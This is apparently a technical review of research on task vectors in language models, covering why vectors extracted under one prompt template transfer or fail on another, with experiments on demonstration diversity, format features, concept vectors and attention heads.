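*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested task vectors on prompts with only an arrow between input and answer. Without demonstrations in the prompt, task vectors raised accuracy to between 62% and 85% on four families of tasks, but only from 10% to 42% on a fifth, bijections. No two inputs to a bijection share an answer, so repeating a common answer gains little. But bijections were also the hardest family when the prompt had demonstrations and no task vector was used, with 51% accuracy after two demonstrations, compared with 61% to 82% for the other families. Their lower accuracy with task vectors may therefore have nothing to do with the answer set.

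### The words in the demonstrations

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that the vector from a prompt with several demonstrations is close to a weighted sum of each one's contribution, with more weight on demonstrations that make the task clearer. If so, features shared by all the demonstrations should accumulate, while features that vary should partly cancel. A prompt that repeats the same few words could therefore produce a vector for something other than the intended task.

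This appears to have happened in an experiment posted online in 2026. The experimenters extracted vectors from Llama-3.2-3B for moving a month forward by $k$ places, with $k$ from 0 to 11. For $k = 3$, the demonstrations included "March" with the answer "June" and "April" with "July". They mainly used head-sum vectors and varied which months could appear in the demonstrations while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed.

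All the vectors passed three common checks.

1. The model could do the task from the demonstrations, including on months it had not seen in them.
2. The vectors were stable. Two vectors extracted from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of at least 0.98.
3. Adding the vectors to zero-shot prompts improved accuracy. Even for the worst set of months, average accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.26.

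The experimenters then took the share of the steered model's answers that were correct and subtracted the share that were a month next to the queried one. This margin is +1 if every answer reflects the intended shift and -1 if every answer is a neighbouring month. It excludes shifts of 0, 1 and 11, for which the correct answer is the queried month or a neighbour.

| Months in the demonstrations | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy from demonstrations on the hardest shift | Margin |
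|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | -0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | -0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | -0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | -0.94 |

With demonstrations from September to December, 95% of the steered answers were neighbours of the queried month, split about evenly between the month before and the month after. The vectors encoded "a month next to this one" and ignored $k$. When the queries were also limited to those four months, every answer was a neighbour, so unfamiliar test months alone can't explain the failure. The experimenters tried 672 combinations of layer, strength and other settings, and none gave the faulty vectors a positive margin.

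The average accuracy hid this. The unsteered model repeated the queried month, which is right only for a shift of 0, so its accuracy was 1/12, or 0.08. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, average accuracy would be 3/12, or 0.25, almost the same as the 0.26 that looked like success.

Stability was misleading for a different reason. The 12 shift vectors shared a component that accounted for 80% to 95% of them, and the size of the shift contributed only a small correction to it. Two extractions can agree closely on the shared component even if the correction is wrong.

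Accuracy from demonstrations was also misleading here, although it was the best of the compared predictors of how well vectors work across Nadaf's tasks. It was higher for all four sets with faulty vectors than for the two sets with working ones. Having fewer distinct months probably made the prompts easier for the model to complete but gave the vector less information about the shift.

#### Limits of the month experiment

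The experimenters attribute the failure to the number of distinct months, but the four sets with faulty vectors are also runs of consecutive months, while the two with working vectors are not restricted to a short run. Using consecutive months may itself lead the model to encode "next to". The result also comes from one small model and one family of tasks. Vectors extracted by the method of Hendel and colleagues had negative margins for every set, including the set of all 12 months, so they provide no comparison.

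The vectors from all 12 months are evidence against pure answer promotion, because every shift has the same 12 answers. A vector that only raised the scores of months would give a query the same answer for every shift. That answer could be right for at most one of the nine shifts in the margin, so accuracy could not exceed 11%. A margin of +0.35 requires an accuracy of at least 35%, so these vectors must carry some information about the mapping, at least under the template they came from.

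The experiment shows that a vector could have similar accuracy on A and B while performing the wrong task on both, though it did not test transfer between templates. It also supports using real vectors as controls, because chance levels based on random numbers were up to 156 times too low or 100 times too high compared with those from real vectors with shuffled shift labels.

Low diversity is unlikely to explain the differences between Nadaf's source templates, because all templates for a given task use demonstrations from the same pool of at least 60 word pairs. Low diversity might still matter for tasks with few possible answers, such as object colours.

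One could test this hypothesis by comparing demonstrations that use four distinct months with ones that use nine, and separately comparing consecutive months (January to April) with spaced ones (January, April, July and October). Both comparisons should test each vector on its own template and a new one, and count intended and neighbouring answers separately. If varied demonstrations improve transfer, they should shrink the drop in accuracy from the original template to the new one, not just raise accuracy on both.

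### How often word pairs occur in training text

A model's training data probably contains "France" and "Paris" together far more often than a star and its constellation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined whether this frequency affects how a model represents the relation between two terms. They studied 24 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a company's headquarters, in two sizes of the OLMo model and in GPT-J. All three have public training data, so the researchers could count how often the terms occurred together.

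For each relation, they tried to approximate the model's computation with a single linear formula:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is a middle layer's representation of the subject, such as France, and $o$ is the final representation, from which the model predicts the answer. They estimated the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ from eight examples per relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit one subject's representation so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "Rome" for France. The share of edits that worked is called *causality*.

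Causality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and the answer occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Merullo and colleagues also tested eight training checkpoints of the OLMo models and found that it didn't matter how early in training the model reached the threshold.

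A model can know a relation without representing it this way. The larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars after five demonstrations, but causality was 44%. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. For eight common-sense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation between frequency and causality was weaker, at 0.42. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, since testing one would require training new models on altered data.

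The study concerns relations rather than templates. How often "France" and "Paris" occur together doesn't depend on whether the prompt is "The capital of France is" or "capital(France) =". This frequency is therefore the same for all 56 pairs of templates in a task and can't by itself explain why some transfer better than others. It might explain differences between tasks, but that is uncertain because a task vector is a fixed addition to the residual stream, whereas the formula transforms each subject separately.

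The frequency of the template's wording could also matter. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the way a text presents a fact has little influence on linear representations, but they did not test this. Nadaf's results give little support to the idea that more common wording works better. On Llama Base, the worst source template for capital cities is "{X}'s capital city is" and the best is "country_capital: {X} →", although the first is ordinary English and must be far more common in training text.

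A direct test would use a model with public training data and split the word pairs for one task into common and rare pairs. The two groups should have equally long words and similar accuracy with demonstrations, so that they differ mainly in how often the words in each pair occur together. One would then extract vectors from each group under template A and test them on new pairs from the same group under A and B. If frequency affects transfer, the rare pairs should lose more of their improvement when the template changes. If both groups lose the same amount, frequency affects how well the model knows the pairs but not how well the vectors transfer.

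### Words shared between templates

Two templates may share a word that names the task, such as "opposite", or the final token, where researchers usually extract and add the vector. None of the studies discussed so far isolates the effect of either overlap, so the evidence is indirect.

Nadaf compared transfer between templates of the same style with transfer between styles. On Llama Base, average accuracy was 0.424 within a style and 0.438 across styles. A shared style gave no measurable advantage on any of the six models. This comparison is relevant to shared endings because both question templates for every task end in a question mark.

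But this comparison is a weak test of them. Counting the endings in Nadaf's list of templates shows that 35% of same-style pairs end in the same word or mark, compared with 3% of different-style pairs, so any benefit of a shared ending would appear at only about a third of its real size. Given the published test statistics, the comparison could fail to detect a benefit of up to 0.19 in accuracy on Llama Base.

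Comparing accuracy within and across templates gives a tighter limit on how much a shared ending can matter. In Nadaf's study, accuracy drops by only 0.02 to 0.06 on average when the template changes, even though more than nine in ten pairs of different templates end differently. The average effect of a shared ending must therefore be small, though it could be larger for particular tasks. One reason may be that mean-difference vectors subtract prompts with the same ending, which removes part of the ending's contribution.

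The evidence on task names is weaker because Nadaf's templates vary them little. All eight capital-city templates contain "capital", for example, so every pair shares the name. The antonym templates are split evenly between "opposite" and "antonym". Among those with "opposite", in-template accuracy ranges from 0.10 to 0.90, so the name alone doesn't determine how good the source vector is.

Four templates would be enough to separate the effects of the name and the ending:

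| | Ends in "is" | Ends in an arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Names the task "opposite" | The opposite of {X} is | The opposite of {X} → |
| Names the task "antonym" | The antonym of {X} is | The antonym of {X} → |

Each template has one partner that shares only the name, one that shares only the ending and one that shares neither. Testing all pairs in both directions gives four results of each kind. In each group of four, every template is the source once and the target once, so differences in vector quality and target difficulty cancel out. If pairs with a shared ending have higher average accuracy than pairs that share neither, the ending helps transfer. The same comparison for pairs with a shared name shows whether the name helps.

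## Format features as an explanation

Templates that share most of their words can call for different kinds of answer. The answer to "The opposite of salty is" is "sweet", but if four lettered options follow the same sentence, the answer is a letter. Templates with no words in common can also call for the same kind of answer, such as a single English word. If a task vector encodes the kind of answer along with the task, it may fail on a template that calls for a different kind.

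The simplest version of this hypothesis splits the vector from template A into a task part and a format part:

$$v_A = t + f_A$$

In the earlier two-part example, vectors with a low cosine were interchangeable because later layers ignored the format part. Format can explain failed transfer only if later layers act on $f_A$, for instance by favouring French words on a prompt that needs an English one. The hypothesis therefore predicts that when transfer fails, the model will perform the right task but give an answer that suits template A.

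### The same concept in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues varied the format much more than Nadaf did. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tense and plurals. Each concept appeared as open-ended questions in English, as open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and as English multiple-choice questions with options (a) to (d). They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format and ran them on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

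They built their head-sum vectors as Todd and colleagues did, except that they ranked the attention heads by average effect across all three formats. The same heads therefore produce every vector, so any difference between formats comes from those heads' outputs.

On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, vectors for different concepts had a mean cosine of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The researchers don't claim this for English and French. In the two-part example, cosines like these would mean the format part is about three times as long as the task part.

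The vectors still grouped by format when the model answered multiple-choice questions with the word itself instead of a letter. This suggests that letter answers alone don't explain why the two types of question differ. Three heads ranked in the top ten for every format separately, and their outputs for the same concept were still nearly orthogonal between the two types of question.

These heads carried useful information across formats despite their low cosines. The researchers also patched activations between formats on the same model, with clean prompts in one format and scrambled prompts in another. The table gives the average rise in the probability of the right answer for the most effective head.

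| Format the output came from | Format of the scrambled prompt | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 |
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 |
| English, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| French, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

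Outputs from multiple-choice prompts helped on open-ended English prompts about as much as open-ended English outputs helped on French ones. But open-ended English outputs had almost no effect on multiple-choice prompts. Cosine similarity can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions. Multiple-choice prompts may be hard to improve with any patch, since the right letter depends on the order of the options, which an average over prompts can't contain. Patching multiple-choice outputs into scrambled multiple-choice prompts would help test this.

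### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose output depends on the concept more than on the format. Their method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience and doesn't measure a head's effect on the answer.

1. Record one head's output at the last token of each of the 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
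3. Label each pair 1 if both prompts pose the same concept, in any format, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the cosines and the labels:

$$\text{score} = \rho\big(\cos(a_i, a_j),\; \mathbf{1}[\text{concept}_i = \text{concept}_j]\big)$$

A head scores well if its output for an English antonym prompt resembles its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt more than its output for an English synonym prompt. The researchers add up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the sum a *concept vector*. These vectors still contain some format information. On the larger Llama, concept vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.55.

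The two kinds of vector come from mostly different heads. The top five heads by causal effect and the top five by concept score share no heads in any of the four models. The top 20 by each measure share one head in the smaller Llama, none in the larger Llama, four in the smaller Qwen and one in the larger Qwen.

The two sets are related, though. They share between 6 and 39 of their top 100 heads, depending on the model. That is three to seven times as many as two random sets would share, given the number of heads in each model.

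### Steering towards "sweet"

To compare the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with two competing tasks. Each prompt has three demonstrations of one concept, such as antonyms, then two of English-to-French translation, then a query. Models tend to continue translating, and the aim of steering is to bring back the first concept.

For the query "salty", the larger Llama on its own gives a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gain the most probability from antonym vectors extracted in each format, and by how many percentage points.

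| Source of the antonym vector | Head-sum vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | sweet +56, fresh +16 | sweet +49, fresh +8 |
| French, open-ended | su +31, dou +27 | sweet +54, fresh +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12 |

The head-sum vector from French prompts produces the kind of error the hypothesis predicts. "Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", both French words for "sweet", so the model gives the antonym, but in the language of the source prompts. The vector from multiple-choice prompts shows signs of the layout but not of the antonym. Concept vectors make "sweet" more likely regardless of which format they come from.

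The multiple-choice result is a little odd. The example prompt that Opiełka and colleagues publish ends in an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter. A vector extracted at the bracket should make letters more likely, but "A" gains only one point. Perhaps they extracted the vector one token earlier, or it encodes the layout as a whole.

This is one query on one model, but the averages over 100 prompts per concept show a similar pattern. Head-sum vectors have the larger effect when the source format matches the prompt, but often lose it when the formats differ, especially if the vectors come from multiple choice. Vectors from Spanish prompts raise the probability of *French* answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts do. They seem to carry a general foreign-language signal, with the prompt determining which language. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, however,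 the shift towards French is negligible.

Steering strength may exaggerate these format effects. Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the strength. For the larger Llama, the best settings were five heads at ten times their normal output. For the smaller Llama, the head-sum vector came from only one head. In the patching experiment, where heads kept their normal output size, outputs from multiple-choice prompts still made the right open-ended answer more likely. A format component that is harmless at normal strength could dominate at ten times that strength. Testing the same vectors at several strengths, and counting brackets and French words separately from right answers, would show whether this happens.

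The researchers also measured consistency by comparing the model's output distributions after steering with vectors from different formats. Concept vectors gave more similar distributions. But this measure favours weak vectors, since two vectors with no effect would leave identical distributions. The rise in "sweet" is better evidence because it can only occur if the vector changes the output.

#### The cost of concept vectors

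Concept vectors have smaller effects than head-sum vectors when the formats match, and almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. Activation patching doesn't select the concept vectors' heads, even across formats. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a concept vector can strengthen a concept already in the prompt but can't introduce one. They suggest that the concept vector's heads may detect the task while the head-sum vector's heads carry it out, or that the concept vector's heads may form a backup mechanism with no role in normal use.

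This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use a vector from template A on a bare prompt in template B. It may be less severe for templates like Nadaf's, which name the task in words. "Antonym(salty) =" already contains the concept, so a concept vector might strengthen that concept without any demonstrations. Comparing this template with "salty →" would test that.

### The null result on style

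Nadaf found that a shared style gives no measurable advantage, which seems to contradict the format hypothesis. The table gives the averages for all six models.

| Model | Accuracy within a style | Accuracy across styles | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Base | 0.424 | 0.438 | 0.72 |
| Llama Instruct | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.99 |
| Gemma Base | 0.613 | 0.644 | 0.40 |
| Gemma Instruct | 0.723 | 0.735 | 0.72 |
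| Mistral Base | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.456 | 0.478 | 0.58 |

Source and target effects cancel out in this comparison because each template has exactly one partner in its own style. They also cancel out in the comparison between in-template and cross-template averages.

However, the statistical test is weak. Only 8 of the 56 pairs for each task are within a style, or 96 of 672 per model. The published t values imply a standard error of about 0.04, which is what an unpaired test on all 672 pairs would give if accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Much of that spread comes from the difference between easy tasks, such as plurals, and hard ones, such as reversing words.

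Comparing pairs within each task would remove this source of noise. Based on the share of variation Nadaf attributes to tasks, the standard error would shrink by about a quarter on Llama Base and a third on Mistral Instruct. An even better test would compare the real division of the eight templates into four pairs with the 104 other possible divisions. If style matters, the real division should give higher within-pair accuracy than most of the others. Combining the 12 tasks would make this test sensitive.

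The averages also seem to include tasks on which steering fails. The nine tasks that pass Nadaf's threshold on Llama Base have an average cross-template accuracy of 0.56, so the figures of 0.424 and 0.438 make sense only if the three failing tasks are included. Vectors that don't work can't benefit from a matching style, so including them dilutes any effect. Allowing for this, the Llama Base data are compatible with a same-style advantage of up to about 0.08 on the tasks where steering works.

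The style labels are a rough measure of format. "The past tense of {X} is" counts as natural and "The simple past form of {X} is" as formal, although they are nearly identical. "Yesterday I {X}, so I" also counts as natural but looks nothing like either of them. The results support the conclusion that these four style labels don't help much in predicting transfer, which is narrower than Nadaf's conclusion that task vectors encode an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style.

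### Why the two studies differ

The most obvious difference between the studies is that Nadaf changed the wording of the templates, while Opiełka and colleagues changed the language and the type of question. All of Nadaf's templates gave instructions in English and asked for a short answer in open-ended form. A vector that encodes "answer with one English word" would therefore transfer well among almost all of Nadaf's templates and fail in the cases that Opiełka and colleagues tested.

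Model size may also matter. The shift towards French appeared only in models with 70 billion parameters or more, while Nadaf's models have 7 to 9 billion.

The scoring also differs. Nadaf's substring matching would count "(sweet" as correct. Opiełka and colleagues measure the probability of the right next token, so the same output would count as a failure. Nadaf's vectors could therefore carry some format features without losing accuracy.

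#### Subtracting a baseline

Another possible reason is the way each study builds its vectors. Suppose that the activation at the end of a prompt with demonstrations is a sum of four parts: a general part $b$, the layout $\ell_A$ that is visible even in a bare prompt, the task $t$, and the answer format $g$ that the demonstrations reveal. The mean-difference vector subtracts a bare prompt in the same template:

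$$(b + \ell_A + t + g) - (b + \ell_A) = t + g$$

Subtraction cancels the layout but leaves the answer format. Opiełka and colleagues subtract nothing, so their head-sum vectors keep everything the selected heads output about all four parts. This could explain why format dominates their vectors, but it is an inference from the two methods, since neither study compares them on the same prompts.

An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies include, could check it by extracting four vectors from the same prompts:

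| | No baseline | Bare-prompt baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | Mean activation | Mean-difference vector |
| Selected heads only | Head-sum vector | Head-sum vector minus the same heads' average output on bare prompts |

Each vector would come from open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple-choice prompts, and the test would use bare prompts in all three formats. If subtraction removes the harmful format features, the vectors in the right-hand column should lose less accuracy when the format changes. If all four lose about the same amount, the studies' results differ because they tested different formats. The experiment should include a larger model, since the smaller ones showed little of the shift towards French.

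### Removing or swapping the format part

The studies so far show only that format features accompany success or failure. A direct test would change the format part of a vector and leave the task part alone.

Suppose someone wants to use the antonym vector from multiple choice (A) on open-ended questions (B). They can estimate each format part by averaging the vectors for $n$ *other* tasks:

$$m_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \neq t} v_{s,A}, \qquad m_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \neq t} v_{s,B}$$

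They can then remove A's format and insert B's:

$$v_{\text{swap}} = v_{t,A} - m_A + m_B$$

If every vector is the sum of a task part and a format part, then $m_A = f_A + \bar t$ and $m_B = f_B + \bar t$, where $\bar t$ is the average task part of the other tasks. Subtracting $m_A$ from the antonym vector $t + f_A$ and adding $m_B$ cancels the $\bar t$ terms and leaves $t + f_B$, the vector that antonym demonstrations in B would have produced. Subtracting $m_A$ without adding $m_B$ removes A's format but leaves $t - \bar t$ instead of $t$ alone. With six other tasks whose task parts are orthogonal and equal in length, $\bar t$ is 41% as long as a single task part.

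The experiment would add five vectors to the same bare prompts in B.

| Vector | Contents under the hypothesis | What its accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| $v_{t,A}$ | $t + f_A$ | Ordinary transfer |
| $v_{t,A} - m_A$ | $t - \bar t$ | Transfer without A's format |
| $v_{\text{swap}}$ | $t + f_B$ | Transfer with B's format |
| $m_B$ | $\bar t + f_B$ | The effect of B's format without the antonym task |
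| $v_{t,B}$ | $t + f_B$ | B's own vector, for comparison |

Format is responsible for the failure if the swapped vector recovers most of the performance gap between A's vector and B's own, while $m_B$ alone does not. If $m_B$ does just as well, the vector isn't supplying the task. Inserting the format part of an unrelated third template would test whether the improvement depends on B's format in particular.

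The swap might also fail because the format's effect on the activation depends on the task instead of being a fixed addition. An average over other tasks would then be a poor estimate of that effect. Measuring the cosine between $v_{\text{swap}}$ and $v_{t,B}$ would reveal this without any steering.

#### Can a fixed vector replace a change of prompt?

A related experiment gives some reason to expect partial success. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, presented the same texts or images to a model under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They used three language models and three vision-language models. For each pair of prompts, they fitted several mathematical maps from the activations under the first prompt to those under the second. The simplest map adds one fixed vector $b$ to every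 activation, as the swap does. A more flexible one, an affine map, can also mix dimensions:

$$f(x) = x + b \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x) = b + (x - a)M$$

On texts and images not used for fitting, the fixed vector accounted for the largest share of the explained change. The researchers then ran the model under the first prompt and replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the mapped version. The fixed vector alone moved the answers substantially towards the second prompt's task, and the more flexible maps brought them closer. The fitted maps were also largely stable when the second prompt was reworded.

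These prompts change the question rather than the format, so the experiment doesn't show that a format swap would work. One group of prompts comes close to a format swap by changing "What emotion does this text express?" to the yes-or-no question "Does this text express joy?" A fixed vector again accounted for the largest share of the change, but Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested the effect on behaviour only for open-ended target questions.

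If a fixed vector isn't enough, fitting the matrix $M$ would require far more data than a handful of task vectors. One could fit it on activations for hundreds of individual words, each written in both formats, excluding data from the task being tested.

### Which template tokens carry the task

Format may also affect an earlier stage, when the model collects information about the task from the demonstrations. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, found that models rely mostly on the activations at the template tokens, which are the same in every demonstration. In "Article: ... Answer: Sports", these tokens are "Article:" and "Answer:", even though the words of the article seem more informative.

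They gave models four demonstrations of text classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. They blocked the test question from attending to certain tokens in the demonstrations, but always left the demonstrated answers visible. The table shows average percentage accuracy over six datasets.

| What the test question could attend to, besides the answers | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
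| All tokens | 70.7 | 80.2 |
| All except content words | 66.9 | 79.6 |
| All except template tokens | 37.9 | 57.4 |
| Only template tokens | 67.3 | 79.2 |
| Only content words | 37.9 | 49.5 |
| No demonstrations | 36.0 | 59.5 |

The content words still matter, but mostly through the template tokens. When Bai and colleagues deleted the content words from the prompt instead of just blocking attention to them, accuracy fell by a further 5.5 to 17.9 percentage points on four Llama-type models. The template tokens must therefore have absorbed information from the content words before them. The newline between lines may absorb much of this information. Bai and colleagues count it as both a template token and a *stopword* (their term for punctuation and function words), so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of "Answer:".

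The wording of the template also mattered, but more for some models than others. Replacing "Article:" and "Answer:" with random strings reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 15.5% on the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model, but only from 81.6% to 68.2% on the 33-billion-parameter version. Using different random strings in each demonstration reduced accuracy further, to 11.6% and 64.2%. Repeating the same strings therefore seems to help the model collect the task information.

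These results are about how well a template produces task information, so they support source quality as an explanation at least as much as format. A template with clear, repeated labels may produce a better vector for every target template. Bare prompts in template B contain no demonstrations, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether B can use the vector. It also used classification tasks with long inputs, which differ from one-word antonym tasks.

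*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a later study, separates storing the task from producing a usable vector. The activations that could carry a task to another prompt came from one format token, the second colon in the template. But a simple classifier could also identify the task at the other format tokens, and after training on those tokens it still worked at the second colon. In Qwen3 models, an effective vector also worked when inserted at several other positions.

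A token can therefore contain readable information about the task without being a good place to extract a vector. This matters when comparing templates that end in different tokens. If a source template produces a weak vector, extracting from its other format tokens would show whether the model failed to encode the task or encoded it usably at another position.

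## Attention heads and attention patterns as an explanation

Attention heads carry information about the task from the demonstrations to the final token. Changing the template could change which heads do this, where in the prompt they look, or how later layers respond to the result. An explanation of transfer based on heads can therefore make any of three claims:

- The same heads write the task to the residual stream under templates A and B.
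- Those heads look at matching positions under both templates, such as the demonstrated answers.
- Later layers respond to the added vector in the same way under both templates.

Only the claim about later layers is directly about transfer. When someone adds A's vector to a prompt in B that has no demonstrations, no head has to extract the task from that prompt, because the heads that produced the vector already extracted it under A. What heads do with demonstrations in B matters only indirectly. If the same heads write similar output there, later layers probably respond to it similarly too.

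Most of the evidence concerns which attention heads write the task representation. Much less covers which tokens those heads attend to, and almost none covers whether later layers respond differently under different templates.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) writes the two parts of a head's computation as matrices: a query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ for where the head looks and an output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ for what it writes. Leaving out normalisation, the head's output at the last token $n$ is

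$$a = \sum_{i \le n} w_i \, x_i W_{OV}, \qquad w_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\left(\frac{x_n W_{QK}\, x_i^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ and $d$ is a scaling constant. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and form the attention pattern.

Different attention patterns can produce the same output. After "The opposite of hot is cold", a head might attend to "cold". After "antonym(hot) = cold", it might attend to the line break that follows and output nearly the same vector, if the line break's representation already contains information about the answer. A head can also attend to "cold" under both templates but output different vectors, because the words before "cold" affect how the model represents it.

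Task vectors record only outputs, averaged over many prompts, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* points out that this averaging hides how a single prompt forms its vector. The best evidence on attention patterns is still Todd and colleagues' finding in GPT-J that the heads they selected attend mostly to the demonstrated answers.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared heads selected by their attention with heads selected by their output. An *induction head* is one that, when a token appears for the second time, attends to whatever followed it the first time. Yin and Steinhardt measured this on 50 random tokens repeated once. They scored outputs using Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect.

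In seven of the 12 models studied, which have 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by attention and the top 2% by causal effect had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores are still related, because heads in one group usually rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. During training, some induction heads later develop a high causal effect, but none change in the opposite direction.

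Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over all the tasks. When they disabled induction heads, they left the top 2% of heads by causal effect intact, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy with ten demonstrations only slightly, about as much as disabling random heads did. Disabling the heads with a high causal effect reduced it substantially.

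So the attention pattern that defines an induction head doesn't identify the heads that matter most for learning from demonstrations. Attention patterns may still matter, since a test on random tokens can't show where the important heads attend in an antonym prompt. The experiment also tests which heads the model needs when demonstrations are present, so its results may not apply to a bare steered prompt, which has none.

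### Heads for instructions and heads for demonstrations

Davidson and colleagues asked whether a model represents a task the same way when given an instruction as when given demonstrations. They used 50 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. Llama-3.1-405B wrote instructions for each task based on a few examples. One instruction for the antonym task was "Reverse the semantic meaning." The researchers kept the five instructions that worked best for each model and task.

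They extracted a head-sum vector from the instructions in almost the same way as from demonstrations, using the top 20 heads. To rank the heads, they replaced the instruction with uninformative text instead of shuffling the answers in demonstrations.

Adding these vectors raised accuracy on bare prompts from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The table lists the four main models' accuracy (%) without steering and the number of heads in the top 20 for both instructions and demonstrations. The last column is the overlap expected between two random sets of 20 heads.

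| Model | Bare prompt | With an instruction | With ten demonstrations | Shared heads | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.3 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 10.7 | 83.3 | 79.0 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 76.7 | 82.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 7.7 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 4 | 0.4 |

Most of the top heads differ between instructions and demonstrations, but the overlap is about ten times what chance would produce. The heads' average outputs for the two also become more similar in later layers.

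The effect of instructions is spread over more heads than the effect of demonstrations. On average, the top 20 heads for demonstrations have two to five times the causal effect of the top 20 for instructions. In the base models, the heads that rank highly only for instructions are also several layers deeper. This may be why a single insertion layer doesn't work well for both types of vector in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the best layer was 8 for demonstration vectors and 15 for instruction vectors.

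#### Adding both vectors

If the two vectors carry different information, adding both should work better than adding either one. It did on three of the four main models, with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B as the exception. But adding the same vector twice, which doubles its strength, sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit probably comes from the added strength. The advantage of using both was clearer when Davidson and colleagues chose the best layer for each model. A fairer comparison would also tune the strength of each single vector.

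#### Mixing heads and activations

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs over the other. All of these worked less well than the ordinary vectors. Choosing heads with instructions and averaging their outputs over demonstrations mostly worked better than the reverse. As a control, they used heads with almost no causal effect or a negative one, and accuracy was no better than without steering.

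They explain the asymmetry with the causal effects below, given as the average rise in the right answer's probability per head, in percentage points.

| Heads chosen with | Effect measured with | 3B | 3B Instruct | 8B | 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 1.39 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| Instructions | Demonstrations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Demonstrations | Instructions | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
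| Instructions | Instructions | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

In all four models, instruction heads have a larger effect with demonstrations than demonstration heads have with instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that following instructions relies on heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while the heads that matter most for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

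The conclusion changes if one allows for the generally larger effects with demonstrations. One can divide the effect of A's heads under B by the effect of B's own top heads:

$$\text{coverage}_{A \to B} = \frac{\sum_{h \in H_A} \mathrm{CIE}_B(h)}{\sum_{h \in H_B} \mathrm{CIE}_B(h)}$$

Here $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the sets of top heads, and $\mathrm{CIE}_B(h)$ is the causal indirect effect of head $h$ under B. Instruction heads cover 16% to 25% of the effect with demonstrations, while demonstration heads cover 28% to 50% of the effect with instructions. By this measure, the asymmetry is reversed on every model.

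Davidson and colleagues argue that larger effects overall can't be the reason, because the model's median head has a larger effect with instructions. But the median head has almost no effect in either case, so the top heads are a better comparison. The better mixed vector may work well because its activations come from demonstrations, which carry a stronger task signal, rather than because of which heads it uses.

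### Head overlap as a predictor of transfer

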